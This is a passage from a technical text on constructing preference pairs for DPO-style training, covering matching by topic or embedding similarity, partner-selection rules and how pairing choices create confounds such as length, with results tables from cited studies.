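The single-feature formula gives the same order. If one model writes both responses, p_c and p_r start out equal, and only the reward model's scoring can make them differ. The gaps partly cancel in a pool but are the same in every pair of a fixed pairing. This explanation is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the sources on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which may not detect changes in how a model writes.

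The size rule can't rank two responses from the same model, so a developer who uses a single generator again needs a reward model, a judge or an answer key, with whatever biases that brings. The two responses may also hardly differ in quality. The Olmo 3 developers had this problem when nearly all their generators were strong.

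## Matching the two responses by similarity or category

A developer can also keep texts from varied sources and control which ones are paired. Statisticians developed this technique, called *matching*, to compare groups that weren't randomly assigned. If the patients who took a drug are older than those who didn't, a plain comparison mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Matching pairs each patient who took the drug with a similar patient who didn't.

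Exact matching requires the two patients to agree on every listed feature, such as sex, age in years and hospital. Category matching requires only that they fall in the same broad group, such as a ten-year age band. Nearest-neighbour matching combines the features into one distance and pairs each patient with the closest one available. The closest patient may still be quite different, so statisticians often set a maximum distance (a *caliper*) and drop anyone who has no partner within it.

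The two responses in an ordinary preference pair already have the same prompt. Matching on other features matters most when no two items answer the same prompt, as with web articles, photographs or logged clicks.

### Pairing texts that share no prompt

Suppose a developer wants a model to explain how strong the evidence for a claim is, and has thousands of articles, some of which do this. An automatic classifier serves as the ordering rule, so articles with the trait can only be chosen and articles without it can only be rejected. A pairing rule based on categories works like this:

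1. Assign every article to a topic, such as medicine or cooking.
2. Within each topic, shuffle the chosen and the rejected articles separately.
3. Pair them off in order until one side runs out, and discard the rest.

A pairing rule based on embeddings needs no list of topics:

1. Compute an embedding of every article and scale it to length 1.
2. For each chosen article, compute its cosine similarity to every rejected article. This is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. It is 1 for identical embeddings and usually much lower for unrelated texts.
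3. Treat the rejected articles above a minimum similarity as eligible partners, and pick one (the next section compares ways of picking).
4. Discard the chosen article if it has no eligible partner.

DPO also needs a prompt. The developer can write one that suits both texts in a pair, such as "Write a short article about vaccines". If the two texts keep different prompts, the term Z(x) no longer cancels.

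Matching aims to make the two texts in each pair differ only in the target feature, so that nothing else can predict which is chosen. This requires a similarity measure that captures the spurious features but not the target, and a close match for every chosen text.

The first part of the argument holds up well in the log-linear model described earlier. The update from each pair is proportional to the difference between the two texts' features, so a feature that is equal in both gets no update. This is a stronger guarantee than equal averages, which still allow leakage. But it only leaves the model's existing tendency toward the feature unchanged, so pairs of equal length won't reduce padding if the model already pads its answers.

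It may also be impossible for two texts to differ only in the target. An article that explains how strong the evidence is needs a sentence or two to do so. If the developer makes the two articles the same length, the rest of the chosen one must be shorter.

### Medicine and cooking

Matching by category can still leave a difference in length, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 articles with the wanted trait, 800 are about medicine and 200 about cooking. Of 1,000 without it, 300 are about medicine and 700 about cooking. In medicine, articles with the trait average 200 words and those without it average 140. In cooking, the averages are 120 and 80. Lengths within each of these four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 words.

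| Pairing rule | Pairs | Share about medicine | Accuracy from topic alone | Mean extra words in chosen text | Pairs in which chosen text is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | mixed | 75% | 86 | 91% |
| Same topic | 500 | 60% | 50% | 52 | 88% |
| Same topic, lengths within 20 words | about 91 | 47% | 50% | 3 to 4 | 63% |

With random pairing, a model could get 75% of the labels right by always favouring the medical article. Category matching prevents this, because both articles in a pair have the same topic. But a model that always favoured the longer article would still be right 88% of the time, almost as often as with random pairing.

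The maximum length difference greatly reduces this problem but removes more than four-fifths of the remaining pairs. It removes a larger share of the medical pairs, whose two kinds of article differ more in length, so the mix of topics shifts towards cooking. The medical pairs that remain also train the model on atypical articles. The chosen and rejected articles both average about 170 words, which is unusually short for medical articles with the trait and unusually long for those without it.

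Even then, the chosen article is slightly longer in 63% of pairs, although the limit applies in both directions. A developer who searched for partners of similar length, instead of filtering random pairs, would keep more articles. But the imbalance could persist, because the closest available partner for a long article would still usually be a little shorter.

### What an embedding counts as similar

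Embeddings let a developer match responses on many features at once, including some they never thought to list. Whether this helps depends on which features make two texts' embeddings close. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied this for online deliberation, where people write opinions and vote on each other's. They didn't build preference pairs for language models, but their analysis applies to matching with little change.

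They treat an embedding as having two parts at right angles to each other. One carries stance and values, and the other carries everything else, such as wording and style. The cosine similarity of two texts is then a plain sum:

similarity = (similarity in stance) + (similarity in everything else)

On ordinary opinions, the two terms tend to rise together because people who agree often use the same words. Approval was about 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to a participant's own text than for the least similar fifth. This makes cosine similarity look like a measure of agreement.

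To separate the terms, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real opinions in two ways: one version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. This produced 875 *hard triplets*, each consisting of an original and its two rewrites. In one reversal, "It should be legal" became "It should be illegal". A standard embedding model gave this reversal a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than it gave a paraphrase that agreed with the original (0.82).

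The table gives the percentage of triplets in which each model placed the right text closer. In the natural triplets, which come from 11 datasets with 1,462 participants, the right text is the statement the participant rated higher. The tuned versions had further training on synthetic hard triplets about other issues.

| Embedding model | Natural triplets | Hard triplets | Natural, tuned | Hard, tuned |
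|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 | 61.1 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 27.4 |

A score of 6.3% is a serious failure for deliberation but may be an advantage for matching. If the target is a stance, a developer wants pairs that share their wording but differ in stance, and the untuned BGE model would tend to select such pairs as nearest neighbours. The tuned models would be worse for this purpose because they bring together texts that agree. If the target is a style, such as plain wording, the untuned models would pair responses that are already similar in that style, leaving little difference to learn from. An embedding model can therefore work well for one target and badly for another, and a developer can't tell which targets it suits from a high score on a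 general benchmark.

Another weakness is that a single similarity score doesn't show how two texts differ. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 × (1 − similarity), so texts with a similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart. The difference between the embeddings can point in the same direction in every pair. If chosen articles are always slightly more formal, each pair can pass the similarity test even though formality predicts every label.

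A developer could try to remove the target from the embedding before matching. For each topic, Blair and colleagues learned a linear map that reduces the embedding to 20 numbers that predict votes. This raised accuracy to 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, and it needed about 50 labeled triplets to outperform the tuned general model. A matching rule would instead keep the directions that the map discards. Blair and colleagues didn't test this use, and it would need some labels for the target, though not necessarily from people.

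### Chosen and rejected responses from different prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, tested a looser form of embedding matching. Instead of discarding poor matches, their method, RPO, gives them less weight. In each batch of training data, it compares every chosen response with every rejected one, including those written for other prompts. A comparison between chosen response i and rejected response j has the weight

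w_ij = exp( −d_ij / τ ) / (sum of the same term over all rejected responses in the batch)

where d_ij is the distance between the two prompts' embeddings, and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on similar prompts. (The formula as printed has cosine similarity in place of distance, which would favour unrelated prompts, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

With two prompts, the difference in reward includes β × (log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j)), which nobody can compute. Yin and colleagues leave this term out, arguing that similar prompts should have similar values of Z and that the weights suppress comparisons between dissimilar ones. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure whether it holds.

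They trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Comparisons used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Same prompt only (DPO) | 72.26% |
| All prompts, equal weight | 68.36% |
| All prompts, 80% of weight on the same prompt | 69.92% |
| All prompts, weighted by similarity | 78.52% |
| Original pairs broken up, weighted by similarity | 75.00% |

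Mixing prompts without regard to similarity made the model worse than DPO, and weighting by similarity made it better. The last row is the closest to unlabelled collections, because shuffling had separated most chosen responses from the rejected responses they were originally paired with. This version scored higher than DPO with Mistral-7B but lower with LLaMA2-7B, where it scored 61.33% to DPO's 63.67%.

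It is less clear that matching explains the gains. Each comparison drew on only eight prompts per GPU, and eight random dialogues from a large dataset will seldom include similar ones. The weight also multiplies the margin inside the loss, which has the same effect as lowering β. The runs therefore differ both in how they form pairs and in how strongly they hold the model to its starting point. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) applies the same kind of weighting to image generators.

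### When the log doesn't contain a match

Click logs naturally allow category matching, with a single visit as the category. *PAIR* (Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that suggests other members' profiles. Each training example has one profile that a member clicked and three they didn't. The three are drawn first from profiles shown in the same session. Profiles from the same session share a viewer and a time, and they passed the same filters for location, industry, seniority and language. The loss compares one clicked profile with several others at once and isn't DPO, but the pairing problem is the same.

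When a session has fewer than three unclicked profiles, random members fill the remaining places. These members never passed the filters, so anything the filters select for can predict the click. Suppose 90% of both the clicked and the unclicked profiles shown in a session belong to the right industry, compared with 10% of random members. Industry doesn't predict the click when both profiles come from the session. If a third of the profiles on the unclicked side are random fill-ins, the share of that side in the right industry falls to about 63%. By the single-feature formula in the previous section, industry alone then identifies the clicked profile in 63% of all comparisons and in 90% of comparisons with a fill-in.

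Shangguan and colleagues don't measure this effect and leave a comparison of random and shown profiles to future work. Their model picked the clicked profile out of four about 96% of the time, compared with 79% for LinkedIn's existing embedding. But the test examples also included random members, so some of those choices may have been easy. In a live test, the new system raised clicks by 7.5%.

The fill-ins also teach the system that a random stranger is usually a poor suggestion, which it must learn because it searches a very large membership. For that task, the features that separate strangers from plausible suggestions are part of what the system should learn. They would be a confound for a developer who wanted to learn only what members prefer among plausible suggestions, who would do better to discard the incomplete sessions.

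Forum votes introduce a different confound, because two comments on the same post rarely appear at the same time. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, and according to its Hugging Face page, earlier comments tend to score higher because more people see them. A rule that always preferred the higher-scoring comment would therefore partly reward posting early.

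*Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) explains that the dataset's builders kept pairs in which the later comment got more support despite its lower visibility, rather than matching comments by posting time. (One rule on the dataset's page states the reverse, which contradicts the page's own reasoning about exposure.) Choosing pairs this way makes each label more believable, because the winner had less exposure, but it also makes the chosen comment the later one in every pair. If late comments share recognisable features, such as replying to points that others have already made, a model can learn to favour those features. Pairing comments posted within minutes of each other, whichever scored higher, would avoid this, but would probably leave far fewer pairs.

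### Similar pictures, similar sentences

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often describe objects that aren't there. Training against these hallucinations needs rejected responses that are wrong in a believable way. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Align*, produce them by matching images:

1. A strong model describes an image. This is the chosen response.
2. The model blanks out words in the description that refer to objects, attributes or relations.
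3. A search finds the most similar other images in the training set.
4. The model fills in the blanks while looking at the most similar of these images instead of the original.
5. If the completed text has a similarity below 0.95 to the chosen response, it becomes the rejected response. Otherwise the method tries the next image, and drops the example if none works.

A photograph of a kitchen might retrieve another kitchen, and the completed text might then mention a kettle that only the second photograph contains. The two descriptions share all the words outside the blanks, so style and length should differ little. (The algorithm as printed reverses the inequality in step 5, but the description in the text matches the purpose.)

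The limit in step 5 is the opposite of a caliper, since it rejects partners that are too close, in order to exclude completions that aren't wrong. But the similarity comes from all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model that placed the right text closer in only 8.2% of Blair and colleagues' hard triplets. The limit might therefore reject a completion that changes one decisive word, because it scores above 0.95, and accept a harmless rewording.

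Training on the pairs with ordinary DPO raised LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B's score on one part of POPE, a test for hallucinated objects, only from 88.83 to 88.93. Adding a second term to the loss raised it to 90.55, so most of the gain came from this term and not from the pairs of descriptions. The term compares the probability of the same chosen description given the original image and given the retrieved one. Because the text is identical on both sides, its length and style can't predict which side is preferred, though Z again fails to cancel.

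*HII-DPO* (2026) matches descriptions even more closely. The model in training writes both, and the method keeps pairs that are identical up to one sentence, where the chosen description is accurate and the rejected one names an object that isn't in the image. CLIP-DPO, as summarised in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), matches them more loosely. It ranks descriptions by how well they fit the image and picks pairs with a large gap in rank and similar lengths.

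### Measuring the wanted difference against the total

CLIP-DPO's rule combines two aims, a large difference in quality and a small difference in something else. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn the same idea into a single number for responses to the same prompt. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

Here r is the difference between a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives them. When r is small, the numerator is about r/4, so halving both e and p raises DCRM about as much as doubling r.

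Huang and Goyal compared three types of dataset on the same 60,000 prompts. In the first, a single model writes both responses and a reward model ranks them. In the second, two models write one response each and a reward model ranks them. In the third, the same two models write the responses, but the stronger model's response is always the preferred one. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, whose length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.57% before training.

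| Who wrote the responses | Ordering rule | e | p | DCRM × 100,000 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training | Reward model | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 370 | 92 | 2.87 | 15.89% |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.49% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.13% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Gemma always wins | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.26% |

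The win rate rises with DCRM throughout this table. Across all the paper's datasets, the correlation between DCRM and improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, slightly stronger than for any of DCRM's three parts. It was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on a third, MT-Bench. But the datasets also differ in the source of their responses, and training on a model's own responses may help for reasons other than the closeness of the paired responses.

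The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the ordering rule. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher about 70% of the time, so always labeling Gemma's response as preferred reversed about 30% of the labels. Training on these labels lowered the model's win rate without length correction from 10.43% to 8.99%. Its answers also became more like Gemma's in style. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most during training, five were parts of emojis, and most of the rest were formatting marks.

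Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to pick the three most prominent differences between two responses from a list of 11 relevant features, such as correctness and helpfulness, and a longer list of irrelevant ones, such as humour and tone. They counted a difference as desired if the feature was relevant and the chosen response was better on it. In pairs of the model's own responses, 41.8% of differences were desired, compared with 36.3% when Gemma's response was always the chosen one. The gap was wider when they compared answers from before and after training, where 29.8% of differences were desired for the model trained on its own responses and 18.8% for the model trained on the pairs with Gemma.

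This supports the idea that models learn unwanted differences along with wanted ones. It isn't an independent check on DCRM, though, because the relevant features come from the reward model that computes r. These features also include verbosity, so some differences in length could count as desired.

A better test keeps the responses the same and changes only how they are paired. The usual method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. *Best-of-N²* pairing picks the pair with the highest DCRM from all possible pairs. Each entry below gives the win rate for the usual method, then for *Best-of-N²*.

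| Model in training | Its own responses | Mistral-7B's responses | One response from each of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 22.36 → 22.41 | 15.49 → 17.42 | 16.20 → 16.82 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.80 → 24.77 | 19.43 → 21.73 | 21.72 → 24.53 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 27.03 → 28.08 | 22.96 → 26.71 | 24.41 → 26.14 |

DCRM does better in all nine comparisons, although some of the gains are tiny. This is fairly good evidence that closer pairs help when the score gap stays large. LLaMA-2's own responses were already similar to each other, which may be why choosing closer pairs barely helped there.

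### Editing one response into a match

If no close partner exists, a developer can make one. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give GPT-4 both responses from an existing pair and have it edit only the faulty parts of the losing one, using the winning one as a guide. The edited version becomes the chosen response, and the original losing response stays as the rejected one. They call this step *bridging* and the whole method BMC. Bridging resembles the contrastive revision described earlier, except that the editor sees a better answer.

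The gain is clearest in their question-answering data. There, the original chosen response came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model being trained, so the source of the text predicted every label. After bridging, the chosen response keeps most of the model's wording. With ordinary DPO, average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks rose from 61.3% to 63.4%. It reached 65.1% with a modified loss that gives more weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses.

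For general instructions, bridged pairs raised Llama3-8B-Base's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.0% to 20.6%, again with ordinary DPO. The uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4% because the answers were about a quarter shorter. These results are consistent with the original pairs rewarding length and the bridged pairs rewarding it less.

Improving the losing response worked better than making the winning one worse. With the modified loss, the win rate was 22.4% when GPT-4 improved the losing response using the winning one as a guide, and 19.8% without the guide. It was 18.9% when GPT-4 made the winning response worse using the losing one as a guide. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating realistic mistakes. Bridging also shares a weakness of contrastive revision, because the editor's style appears only in the chosen response.

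### When the match is too close

Matching responses on a similarity measure that includes the target shrinks the target difference along with every other difference. In Blair and colleagues' decomposition, the target part of an embedding is at right angles to the rest, so the squared distance between two texts is the squared difference in the target plus the squared difference in the rest. The target difference can therefore be no larger than √(2 × (1 − similarity)). A minimum similarity of 0.80 limits it to 0.63, 0.95 limits it to 0.32, and 0.99 limits it to 0.14.

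Labels also become less reliable as the reward gap narrows. A scorer that follows the Bradley–Terry model orders a pair correctly only 55% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.2. Very close matching may therefore produce pairs that provide little training signal and are often mislabeled.

When Huang and Goyal removed the score gap from DCRM, so that it picked the two most similar responses, LLaMA-2's win rate fell from 22.41% to 14.81%, close to the untrained model's 12.57%. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.04%, but the model did worse on Arena-Hard. At least in this setting, a large gap in quality mattered much more than a close match.

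Jiang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback's pairs into six equal groups by relative edit distance, trained Llama3-8B on each group with DPO, and found that a middle range of distances worked best.

| Average edit distance | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 7.68% | 9.49% | 10.50% | 10.01% | 8.57% | 7.91% |

The model improved least when trained on the closest or the most distant pairs. Each group has different prompts, which confounds the comparison, and prompts with short factual answers may produce closer pairs. But bridging the closest group brought its pairs even closer, to an average distance of 0.45, and the win rate rose from 7.68% to 10.82%. Two responses that happen to be alike often differ little in quality, whereas an edited pair can be just as close and still contain a correction, because the editor changed the text to fix it.

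## Choosing one partner when several would do

Matching often leaves several eligible partners. A chosen article about vaccines may have five rejected articles on the same topic, all above the minimum similarity, and the developer's code must pick one.

| Rule | How it picks |
|---|---|
| First match | Takes the first candidate in the list that meets the matching condition and ignores the rest |
| Random choice | Draws one of the eligible candidates at random |
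| Nearest match | Compares all eligible candidates and takes the most similar |
| Optimal assignment | Considers all the chosen texts together and finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance |
| Choice by score | Takes the candidate at a particular point on a judge's or reward model's scale, often the lowest |

First match takes the least computation because the search can stop at the first suitable partner. Optimal assignment takes the most, since the running time of standard algorithms grows roughly with the cube of the number of texts.

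*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) uses the nearest match among four sampled responses to the same prompt. A judge ranks the responses, and the top one is paired with the lower-ranked response whose log-probability under the reference model is closest to its own. This gives the model difficult comparisons, but close pairs are harder to label. The paper reports human agreement of 72% for pairs with a log-probability gap of about 0.08 and 90% for those with a gap of about 0.55.

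### First match copies the order of the list

Suppose every chosen article has five eligible partners, and all articles, chosen and rejected, are equally likely to have any length from 100 to 300 words. If each partner is picked at random, both sides average 200 words and length doesn't predict the label.

If the file lists the rejected articles from shortest to longest, first match always takes the shortest of the five. On average, the smallest of k values drawn uniformly at random lies 1/(k + 1) of the way up the range, so the selected rejected articles average 100 + 200/6, or about 133 words. The chosen article is longer than its partner in five pairs out of six, because it is the shortest of the six texts only one time in six.

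A larger pool of eligible partners makes the length confound worse. The rejected articles average 167 words when the pool has two partners and about 110 when it has twenty. Collecting more candidates or loosening the matching condition enlarges the pool.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that shows where such pairs lead. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_c and π_r, the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

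π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x) )^(1/β)

Like the DPO loss, the formula contains no term for quality, so training raises the probability of whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. In the shortest-first example, 100-word articles are 16 times as common as 200-word articles among rejected responses, while the two lengths are equally common among chosen responses. With β at 1, complete training would multiply the odds of a 200-word article over a 100-word one by 16. At the more usual β of 0.1, the factor would be 16 to the tenth power. Real training stops long before that point, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

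Most files have some order, such as by collection date, website or search engine ranking. If one website's articles come first, first-match selection will take most partners from that website, and its house style will predict rejection. Shuffling the candidates separately for each chosen text removes the problem, because taking the first match from a freshly shuffled list is the same as choosing at random. Shuffling the whole file once removes any systematic order, but if the code can reuse partners, the few texts that land at the top will still appear in a large share of the pairs.

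The order of a list can also be harmless. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge from before-and-after screenshots whether an action on a phone was a valid step towards the user's goal. For each action, they sample five responses and sort them into right and wrong by comparing each verdict with a human-checked label. They take up to two wrong responses in the order the model generated them, without ranking them by difficulty, and pair each with a right one.

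Five independent samples from one model with the same settings have no meaningful order, so taking the first two wrong responses is as good as picking two at random. But if the software saved responses as they finished, short ones would tend to come first, as in the sorted file.

A developer could easily test the effect of first match by training one model on first matches and another on random matches from the same candidates, then comparing the models' habits as well as their benchmark scores. Without such a test, a developer can calculate how much the two datasets differ, but not how much of that difference a language model would learn.

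### When partners run out

The code also needs a rule for whether a rejected text can appear in more than one pair. Suppose chosen articles A and B have 180 and 200 words, rejected articles C and D have 195 and 150, and paired articles may differ in length by at most 40 words.

| Procedure | Partner for A | Partner for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, A first | C (15 words apart) | None |
| Nearest match, B first | D (30 words apart) | C (5 words apart) |
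| First match, A first, list begins with C | C (15 words apart) | None |
| First match, A first, list begins with D | D (30 words apart) | C (5 words apart) |
| Optimal assignment | D (30 words apart) | C (5 words apart) |
| Nearest match, reuse allowed | C (15 words apart) | C (5 words apart) |

If text A is matched first, nearest matching can give it the only partner that text B could have had, and B is then dropped from the dataset. Statisticians call this kind of procedure *greedy* because each choice ignores its effect on later ones. They often match the texts in random order, or start with those that are hardest to match. Optimal assignment doesn't depend on order, but it minimises only the distance the developer has specified. The small differences that remain within pairs can still all be in the same direction.

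Greedy matching without reuse also tends to drop texts that come late in the file, because many of their possible partners are already matched, and unusual texts, because they have few possible partners. If the file is sorted from oldest to newest, the finished dataset will contain too few recent articles.

Allowing reuse keeps more of the chosen texts but gives a few rejected ones more influence. If C has an odd turn of phrase, that phrase appears among the rejected texts twice. Q-Reflector's procedure sometimes has to reuse a chosen response instead. When only one of the five responses is right and at least two of the wrong ones are usable, the right response appears in both pairs.

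Dropping matters more than list order in that dataset. Guo and colleagues started with 880 actions and ended with 559 pairs. An action can supply at most two pairs, so at most 559 actions contributed and at least 321 contributed nothing. An action drops out whenever all five responses agree with each other. If each response is right with probability p, the chance of getting both kinds is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

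This is 94% when p is 0.5, but only 41% when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Most pairs therefore come from actions the model gets right about half the time, and few come from those it consistently gets wrong, where it has the most room to improve.

Dropping can also make the verdict a confound. If the model errs mostly by rejecting valid steps, "yes" will be the chosen verdict in most pairs, and the model can lower its loss by outputting "yes" more often.

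### Best against worst

The usual rule for scored responses is *best-versus-worst*, which pairs the highest scorer with the lowest. It gives the largest score gap available, but also the largest expected difference in anything else that raises the score.

Suppose a judge's score is a response's quality plus half its length, where quality and length are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, a response that scores one point higher is then 0.8 points higher in quality and 0.4 points higher in length. The table shows the effect on the pairs. *Best-versus-random* pairs the top-scoring response with a random one from the rest.

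| Pairing rule | Expected quality gap | Expected length gap | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus worst of 2 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Best versus random, 5 samples | 1.30 | 0.65 | 69% |
| Best versus worst of 5 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 78% |
| Best versus worst of 200 | 4.91 | 2.46 | 97% |

Extra samples make length a far more reliable predictor of the label, even though the quality gap stays twice the length gap. With 200 samples, a model that used only length would rank 97% of the pairs correctly.

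The constant ratio also depends on quality and length having the same bell-shaped distribution. Quality often has a ceiling, since a correct answer of "30 tablets" can't become more correct, while length can keep growing. Among 200 responses, dozens may be as good as the prompt allows, and the highest score will then go to the one with the most of whatever the judge wrongly rewards, such as length.

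### The lowest of hundreds makes a poor rejected response

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that best-versus-worst pairing gets worse when developers sample many more responses per prompt. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by a reward model. The trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

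To find out which pairs work better, they sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From each set they took seven responses: the lowest scorer, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side of it. Seven positions allow 21 combinations, so they built 21 datasets for each model and trained 84 models in all. They then repeated some of the combinations for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples, with these win rates:

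| Rejected response | Chosen: highest scorer | Chosen: mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorer | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.4% | n/a |

In experiments by Xiao and colleagues that used the highest scorer as the chosen response, rejected responses anywhere from the mean down to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. The clear failures were pairs with a small score gap and pairs that used the very lowest scorer. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean is crucial.

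The drop in win rate at the bottom of the score range is surprisingly sharp. Replacing the lowest-scoring of 400 responses with the one two standard deviations below the mean, roughly the ninth lowest if scores follow a bell curve, raised the win rate by 7 points.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the score gap, which grows roughly as 2 × SD × √(2 log n) for n samples. They argue that a very large gap saturates the loss, leaving little to learn. But the DPO loss applies σ to the implicit reward margin, which starts at zero for every pair regardless of its score gap. A more likely explanation is that the lowest of several hundred responses is often broken in some unusual way, such as endless repetition, so the model can separate the pair without learning anything about ordinary answers. Consistent with this, the training loss fell furthest on the best-versus-worst pairs.

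They recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although in a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. According to their results, this difference should hardly matter. Performance rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in one model at the end.

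The gain from sampling 400 responses may be modest. Pairing the highest scorer with the response two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1%. An earlier study by other researchers, which Xiao and colleagues use as a baseline, reached 48.2% by pairing the best and worst of only five samples.

### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the rejected response. They gave each prompt five responses of different quality, which a reward model sorted into tiers from best to worst. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs from different tiers and averaged three runs. The untrained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. With prompts from UltraFeedback, the results were:

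| Tier that varies | Rejected varies, chosen always best | Chosen varies, rejected always worst |
|---|---|---|
| Best | n/a | 36.5% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | n/a |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. In a stricter comparison, only the rejected responses changed. Widening the average score gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset added 0.8.

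Pan and colleagues also cite a study by Khaki and colleagues in which best-versus-random pairs did about as well as best-versus-worst pairs. If that holds generally, best-versus-random is the better choice for avoiding confounds, because it cuts the expected length gap from 1.04 to 0.65 in the five-sample example.

They support their view with a proof about a special case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples, so to a first approximation the rejected responses contribute nothing. Training is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

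This seems to contradict the delta learning results, in which imitating the chosen responses could make a model worse while DPO on the same responses improved it. The results probably differ because Pan and colleagues' best responses were good enough to imitate, whereas the chosen responses in the delta learning experiments often came from models no better than the one being trained. Yet Geng and colleagues' pairs, with chosen responses from a 3B model, raised the same Tülu model to about the same AlpacaEval 2 score as Pan and colleagues' best pairs did. The prompts and the number of pairs differed, but a model can evidently reach that score without high-quality chosen responses.

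### Moderate gaps and high scores

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Their responses came from a pool of 17 models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. They compared pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by at least 4. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average over six benchmarks, 1.29 points above the pairs with smaller gaps and 5.42 above those with larger ones.

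They then varied the score of the chosen response while keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore more useful for training than a pair scored 3 and 1, though the gap is the same.

The gap's effect may be partly due to the prompts. A gap of 4 or more is possible only on prompts where responses vary widely in quality, and He and colleagues found separately that such prompts make worse training data. When they added their rules one at a time to a basic recipe, restricting pairs to moderate gaps raised the average only from 42.15 to 42.60, and then requiring high scores raised it to 43.96.

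He and colleagues also tested what happens when one source supplies every response on one side of the pairs. When they paired the model's own responses with other models' responses and let the scores decide which was chosen, the average on three benchmarks was 29.39. The average fell to 23.37 when the chosen response always came from the model itself, and to 15.88 when the rejected response always did, below the untrained model's 16.87. They suspect that a one-sided source gives the model a superficial pattern to learn. When the model's own responses are always rejected, training also keeps lowering their probability.

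### Where the three studies disagree

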